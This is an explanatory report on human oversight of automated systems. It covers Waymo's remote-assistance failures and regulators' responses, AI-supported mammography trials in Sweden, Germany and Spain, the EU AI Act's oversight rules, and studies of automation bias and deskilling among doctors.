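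The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 that involved remote staff. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, and it sent remote staff a query on whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

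The car's first reaction had been right, and the human check reversed it. Waymo's safety model relies on the car to reject bad advice, and the company tests each software release to confirm that the car rejects unsafe paths. A wrong fact is harder for the car to reject, because it asks for help only when it is unsure. A test of the car and the assistant together would have to include assistants who answer wrongly and measure how often the car then proceeds.

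Five other vehicles also passed that bus, so a machine could do better than local drivers at this task and still break the law regularly. These violations don't appear in the crash figures because nobody hit a child. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, since most of the reported violations came after Waymo said that every car had the fix. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

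### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic.

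*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. A video played at a public hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the robotaxis. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

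One remote assistant for every 43 cars is enough when cars need help independently, but in a power cut they all need it at once. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty (Waymo's figure) and 1,000 cars are each waiting at a dark junction for an answer that takes an assistant 30 seconds (both numbers are assumed). The last car waits 1,000 × 30 / 70 seconds, or about seven minutes, and then meets the next dark junction. Cars at the back of the queue for help block the junctions for everyone else, including other Waymos. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

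Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This returns part of the assistants' role to the cars, which should shorten the queue but also removes a check on the cars' judgement. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a failure regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, which could cut both power and communications.

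### Objections to the benchmark

Critics object that "the average human driver" includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and that a driverless taxi should have to be safer than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate.

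A bound is possible even without that number. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate. If careful drivers do 90% of all driving, they would match Waymo's rate only if they had 0.9 × 18%, or about 16%, of the injury crashes. That share seems implausibly low, since other drivers also hit careful ones. The objection therefore does not overturn the result for ordinary injury crashes. It is stronger for particular situations, such as a closed lane that nearly every attentive driver would recognise.

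New cars with good brakes and airbags account for little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, at least in liability claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Critics also point out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. The company answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the seats are occupied. This is a good reply, because the reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries.

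The San Francisco benchmark is more doubtful. Its rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.56). Waymo's cars may handle difficult streets unusually well, or the weighting may overstate how dangerous those streets are for human drivers. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were halved, Waymo's rate would still be 80% lower.

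Waymo produces most of this evidence itself. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. However, Waymo draws its crash counts from reports that it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, which makes deliberate omission risky. The crash data don't cover events that cause no crash, such as a blocked fire engine. In June 2026, a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis allegedly ran red lights, entered crime scenes or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called them largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

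A raw count of crashes can make driverless taxis look more dangerous than they are. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo tripled in Los Angeles in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Finally, the crash record reflects the cars and their remote staff working together. Nobody has published crash rates for the cars without the staff, so a company that copied the software and cut the staff could not claim the same 82%.

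### What regulators demand

Freeways have been the hardest test of whether the average results hold. Waymo began freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. The company paused the rides, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars and returned to freeways in July with new software. By early November three cars had entered another closure, on US Route 101, and one had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

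On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an imminent hazard. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains that the DMV used rules from April 2026 that let it restrict part of a company's operations. The same rules let police cite the company when a car breaks traffic law. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

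To get the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) adds that testing continues with specialists at the wheel. A low average crash rate doesn't show this ability, and Waymo's covers surface streets only. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to handle about 300 varied closures without an error to show a failure rate below 1%. A 1% failure rate may still be too high for a fleet that encounters closures every night.

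At the federal level, NHTSA investigated Waymo and Waymo recalled the cars only after cars had driven past stopped school buses. Markey's staff recommended stricter safeguards for remote assistance when a car has no human driver on board than when it has one.

Britain set its benchmark in advance, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and the roads become safer than they would otherwise be. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, uses a very similar phrase. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

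This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the American average, so it is more demanding than the comparison on Waymo's data page. It is also harder to measure, because police records do not include how many miles careful people drive. Regulators will probably have to compare driverless cars with models of an attentive driver, one situation at a time. A car that drives past a stopped school bus would fail such a test, even if five other drivers had just done the same.

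## AI as a reader of mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening has a human benchmark at least as good as the one for driving. Two radiologists usually read each woman's images, and screening programmes later learn about most of the cancers the radiologists missed. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this benchmark to test whether an AI system could take over part of the second radiologist's work. It included more than 100,000 women.

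### Why two radiologists read each image

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read it independently. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus process usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains.

Adding a second reader increases the share of cancers found. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in one region of Denmark, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers, and double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%. The German programme also uses two readers, but it found only about 70 to 72% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

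Double reading also takes up a lot of radiologists' time, nearly all of it spent on normal images. In NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert says that fewer than one in 100 women screened are found to have cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and she says the number of imaging examinations is growing by about 8% a year. Searching for something rare in a long run of normal images is also the kind of vigilance task that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

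### How MASAI divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to standard double reading. The AI system, a commercial product called Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

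| Function | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the number of readers | Fixed at two | AI score |
| Reading examinations that score 1–9 | Two radiologists | One radiologist |
| Reading examinations that score 10 | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, who also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas |
| Deciding on a recall | Radiologists | Radiologists |

The AI system has a narrow role, but it alone decides how many readers each image gets. Nobody checks whether an image that scored 6 needed a second reader. As a safeguard, a radiologist still looks at every image.

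The reduction in readings follows almost directly from the routing. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. With the other 10% read twice, the average was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured 44.2%.

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The MASAI researchers required that AI-supported reading not lead to meaningfully more of these cancers than standard reading, and set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. AI-supported reading would pass if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to that of standard reading was below 1.2. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer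 Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the margin and the definition.

It is much easier to run an AI system on stored images from women whose later history is known, and researchers have done this many times. A review by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, described in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026), found that AI identified between about 5% and 78% of the interval cancers that had left subtle signs on the earlier mammogram, depending on the study, the system and the method.

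Tests on stored images also don't show how radiologists react to the AI's alerts. An alert helps detect a cancer only if someone acts on it, and radiologists often don't. In a large German study of AI in routine screening, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had just judged normal and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases.

When only the AI would have flagged a woman, researchers also usually can't tell whether the alert was right, because nobody recalled her at the time. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) note this in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, their report on the German study.

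Counting the cancers found during live screening solves these problems, but a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed, because they are found outside it.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure, because some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them on the earlier mammogram. These cases dilute any difference between the groups, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If half of all interval cancers were invisible at screening (an invented figure), a 20% increase in the total would mean a 40% increase in missed visible cancers.

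### What the trial found

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three published analyses, of which the last appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
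| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The arrangement narrowly met its criterion, with the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, just inside the margin. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group to 0.28 more. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

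*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports similar recall rates with AI (2.2%, 95% interval 2.0–2.3%) and without it (2.0%, 1.9–2.2%) in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Some accounts of the trial claimed more than the data support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction caused by AI, although the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference in aggressive cancers is also uncertain. The AI group had 43 interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype, compared with 59 in the other group, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if AI made no difference. The trial was designed to test whether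 AI could reduce reading without a large increase in missed cancers, and the result supports that claim for a 44% reduction.

To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% increase if the two arrangements are equally good, a stricter trial would need roughly a million women in each group.

### The extra cancers

Detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Even a fall of 0.7, the favourable end of the confidence interval, would account for only half of the extra cancers. The others must be cancers that the next screening round would have found or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment that does the woman no good.

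Higher sensitivity does not rule out overdiagnosis. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as one found at screening, so it raises sensitivity.

An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a fair reading, because invasive cancers are more likely to matter than cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to do harm. The next screening round would be more informative, because if the AI group's extra cancers were found early, that group should have fewer left to detect. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had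 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

### Routine use in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, evaluated AI in routine screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use software with AI support. The AI system, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. Two radiologists still read every examination, which counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI-supported software.

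Radiologists could choose which software to use. Some used the AI-supported software to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The researchers had not planned this division of work, which put the easier images in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues therefore had to change their analysis to give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

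| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7–30.8%), compared with about 8% higher in the raw figures. The adjustment also turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues checked the method in several ways, including an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which correctly showed almost no effect. Their estimate is probably about right, but it depends more on the statistical model than MASAI's does, because random assignment made MASAI's two groups comparable without any model.

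PRAIM covered mammography machines from five manufacturers, excluded no radiologist for lack of experience, and continued through ten software updates, three of which changed the AI models. It therefore shows that the higher detection rate is not limited to one Swedish programme. It can't show whether one reader is enough, because every examination had two, and it followed some women for only 200 days, which is too short to count interval cancers.

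PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 were confined to the milk ducts, a 68% rise in such cancers. Invasive cancers rose by 8%, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

### How far the Swedish result applies

MASAI tested one AI product in one country with one type of mammography machine. Its readers had moderate to high experience, according to Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Reader experience matters more here than under double reading, because nine in ten examinations now have no second reader to make up for a weak one. The trial also collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI system works equally well for women of different races and ethnicities.

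The product has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian images. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's routing, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read falls from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the routing would send most of these hardest cases to a single radiologist.

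Routing also depends on a given score meaning the same thing at every site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier test images that they had to reset the threshold. In a programme that routes by score, a similar shift could leave too many suspicious images with only one reader before anyone noticed. Sites therefore need to check the scores on their own images before adopting the arrangement, and again after each update.

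### Images that nobody reads

The AI system could reduce the reading further by dismissing the lowest-risk images without a person looking at them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a feasibility study from 2019, tested this idea on 2,652 stored examinations with Transpara-style scores from 1 to 10. Dismissing examinations with scores up to 5 would have cut the reading by 47% and missed 7% of the examinations with cancer. Dismissing only those with scores of 1 or 2 would have cut it by 17% and missed 1%.

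Much better evidence now comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which applied both methods to the images of the same 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 classified every examination it scored from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This removed 19,917 examinations, or 63.6% of the reading.

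The AI strategy found 228 cancers, 15.2% more than the 198 found by ordinary double reading. The 95% interval for the increase was 6.6% to 24.4%, according to the abstract of *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) on the Institut national du cancer's website. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which did not meet the trial's 5% margin.

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, and double reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. The AI system had dismissed the images for 11 of those 24, or about one cancer in every 1,800 dismissed examinations. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that images the breast in layers. Estimated from the share of examinations dismissed, the rate was about one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for ordinary digital mammograms, so a single threshold may not suit both.

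Supporters of dismissal can reasonably say that a net gain of 30 cancers outweighs the loss of 11. But a programme could have most of the gain without the loss if one radiologist read the low-scoring images, as in MASAI. This would take about 1,800 readings for each cancer that the AI system had dismissed. At 39 seconds each, the average for examinations tagged normal in PRAIM, that is about 20 hours of a radiologist's time, and more if the radiologist missed some of those cancers. Whether that is too much depends mostly on how short of radiologists a programme is.

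PRAIM's data also seem to favour dismissal. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, but the control group's radiologists found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. Although the numbers are small and the readers differed, the "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful, a known risk when doctors work with AI. If so, the 20 cancers understate what a person would find without the tag.

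None of this evidence includes interval cancers. AITIC could not assess them because each woman had both kinds of reading, and doctors treated any cancer that either one found. MASAI does not fill this gap because its radiologists read every image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93–1.04). This result is encouraging, but it also counts only the cancers found.

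Dismissal also removes the easiest way to notice that the AI system has got worse. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of dismissed images, but at the Spanish rate more than half of all samples of 1,000 would contain no cancer that double reading could find. The next sign would be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot, who led AITIC, and her colleagues want automatic checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI system before any programme leaves images unread. Programmes also have no agreed way to choose the threshold. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on 114,229 mammograms, all from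 a single site.

Britain has chosen to keep having a person read every mammogram while it gathers more evidence. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, which began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. In one group the AI system will grade mammograms before specialists read them, and in another it will examine them afterwards. Britain invites women every three years, while Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years, so a cancer that a single reader misses in a British woman will have longer to grow before her next screening.

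## Doctors who must catch an AI's mistakes, and the EU rule on human oversight

In most breast screening programmes that use AI, a radiologist can still overrule it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require someone with that power for every AI system it classes as high-risk. The role, called human oversight, is to watch an AI system and correct, override or stop it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization also rely on human oversight, recommending that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

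### What the Act requires

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where the product falls under a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Much diagnostic software belongs to the second group because EU law treats it as a medical device.

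Article 14 binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
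- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This rule is the Act's closest equivalent to double reading. EU or national law can waive it for the police and border control.

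Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if the system appears to present a risk.

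Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real cases before selling it. A national authority has to approve the test plan, and the test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people have to oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended such tests from Annex III uses to products such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow them for products under separate laws, including cars and aircraft.

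| Provision | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 26 | Deployer | The same dates |
| Article 60 | Provider that wants to test on real cases | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment delayed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market on these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, and this exemption covers every unit of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2029 that has never been subject to Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until then, doctors mostly depend on the older medical device law, which has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The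 AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*.

### No proof that the overseer can do it

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires evidence that a particular doctor can catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the person overseeing the system to be competent, but it names no test, pass mark or record that would show this. Under the amended Article 4, on AI literacy, organisations must help their staff understand AI but explicitly do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

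The Act could be read more strictly, because Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets all the requirements in the same section, including that people can oversee it effectively. A provider would probably have to watch people try to oversee the system to show that. But the provider would choose those users, and the doctors at a hospital that later buys the system would still start untested. Article 60 does not solve this problem, because it permits tests without requiring them and treats the overseers' ability as a precondition for them.

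The rule's effect will depend largely on what evidence inspectors accept. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Companies seem to be starting with the simpler methods. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams offer an organisational chart as evidence. Such a chart shows who holds the role but not whether their oversight works. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both articles, and these could require more.

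### The heart-sound experiment

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment that measured how well doctors fill this role when the AI fails. The experiment was published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system, whose reliability the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

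The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to about 58% in the last. If reliability means the share of correct answers, someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 90% in the first block and 0% in the last. The physicians therefore did worse than the AI in the first block and much better in the last. Every correct answer in the last block required rejecting the AI's advice, and the physicians got about 42% of those cases wrong.

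Six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said so (37.5%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 52%).

The researchers also tested cognitive forcing, a common remedy in which the doctor forms a view before seeing the AI's answer, and found that it did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap may be partly chance, since the groups can't have been much larger than two dozen each, but the result gives no reason to rely on the remedy.

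The researchers call the experiment initial evidence. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. The mismatch may itself have made the cases harder, so trust in the machine might not explain the whole drop.

A rough calculation shows why a physician may not notice a decline in the AI's reliability. Suppose each sound is either normal or abnormal, and a physician working alone is right 80% of the time (an invented figure). The physician and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the AI is right with probability a and the two make mistakes independently, they agree with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

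| AI reliability | Physician and AI agree | Disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 56% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 20% | 8.0 |

The fall from 90% to 60% adds about two disagreements in ten cases, which a physician could easily mistake for a run of difficult patients. The difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 54 cases before the change and 54 after it. Eight disagreements in ten should be obvious, though, so physicians who reported nothing at that stage had probably either stopped judging independently or blamed themselves.

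No individual doctor could detect smaller declines. If reliability slipped from 90% to 88%, agreement would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 11,000 cases before the change and another 11,000 after it. A hospital group could collect that many. Neely reports that the researchers who ran the experiment also favour controls at the level of the organisation. Article 26 already requires monitoring and logs, but the logs would have to include the opinion each doctor formed before seeing the AI's answer. Asking doctors to judge first could therefore still provide useful data, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

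### Automation bias among doctors

The heart-sound result is consistent with many other findings. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Compared with reading electrocardiograms unaided, physicians in a 2003 study did better with correct advice and far worse with wrong advice.

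Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one way to help overseers, and a guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, recommends "explainability dashboards". The evidence that explanations help is poor. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which a systematically biased AI model cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their unaided baseline. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

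Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors who could choose whether to consult a chatbot. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians had 20 hours of AI training, including how to spot errors, and then worked through six cases. Half got correct suggestions from ChatGPT. The other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the training did not protect them.

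This trial is directly relevant to Article 26, which lists training among an overseer's qualifications. But the comparison group received correct advice throughout, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice in the same three cases. Including a group that received no advice would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

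Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. Experience on the job may therefore not teach doctors what a course doesn't, even if they later find out which suggestions were wrong. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, conclude that people's watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and propose changing the design of the systems.

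### When a person and an AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

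Within this average, adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, for example, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to hurt. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

An overseer whose skill stays the same can reduce errors when the AI is often wrong but add errors once the AI improves. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly overrules. The error rate after oversight is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. Suppose the overseer catches and corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, oversight lowers the error rate to 8% + 4% = 12%. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of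 cases, oversight raises the error rate to 0.8% + 4.9% = 5.7%.

According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors frequently make the second kind of mistake, dismissing accurate recommendations in favour of their own first impression.

But an average error rate is not the right measure if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overruled answer. For the AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, the harm per 100 cases is 2 × 10 = 20 without an overseer and 0.8 × 10 + 4.9 = 12.9 with one. Oversight is worthwhile here even though it produces more errors. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but it can't show whether a particular hospital needs an overseer.

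### Losing the skill to oversee

An overseer who can stop an AI system must also be able to work without it. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials that concluded that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it routinely.

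The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This looks like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for process operators, and it came surprisingly fast. Other explanations are possible, because the study was observational. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. This suggests the patients or the workload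 had changed as well. The finding justifies checking doctors' unaided performance, but it does not show how much of the fall was due to the AI.

### The case for oversight

Expert overseers do catch errors that other people miss. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, but the physicians did not follow this pattern. Even in the older mammogram study, experienced readers overruled wrong advice more often than not.

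An opinion article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no argues that human control can work well in clear and stable processes, where people have the capacity to judge for themselves. Doctors can also have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient moved during the scan. In the prostate imaging case described in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, the system sends uncertain scans to manual review, and users can pass a case to a radiologist when the image is poor or the output doesn't match it. People therefore review the cases where the system is weakest, which is where the meta-analysis would predict a benefit.

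Accountability is a separate argument from accuracy. As the Digi.no article notes, nobody can hold an AI system legally or morally responsible, so a person has to answer for the decision. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, refuse the advice or complain about it, which would be valuable even if the doctor never improved on the machine's decisions.

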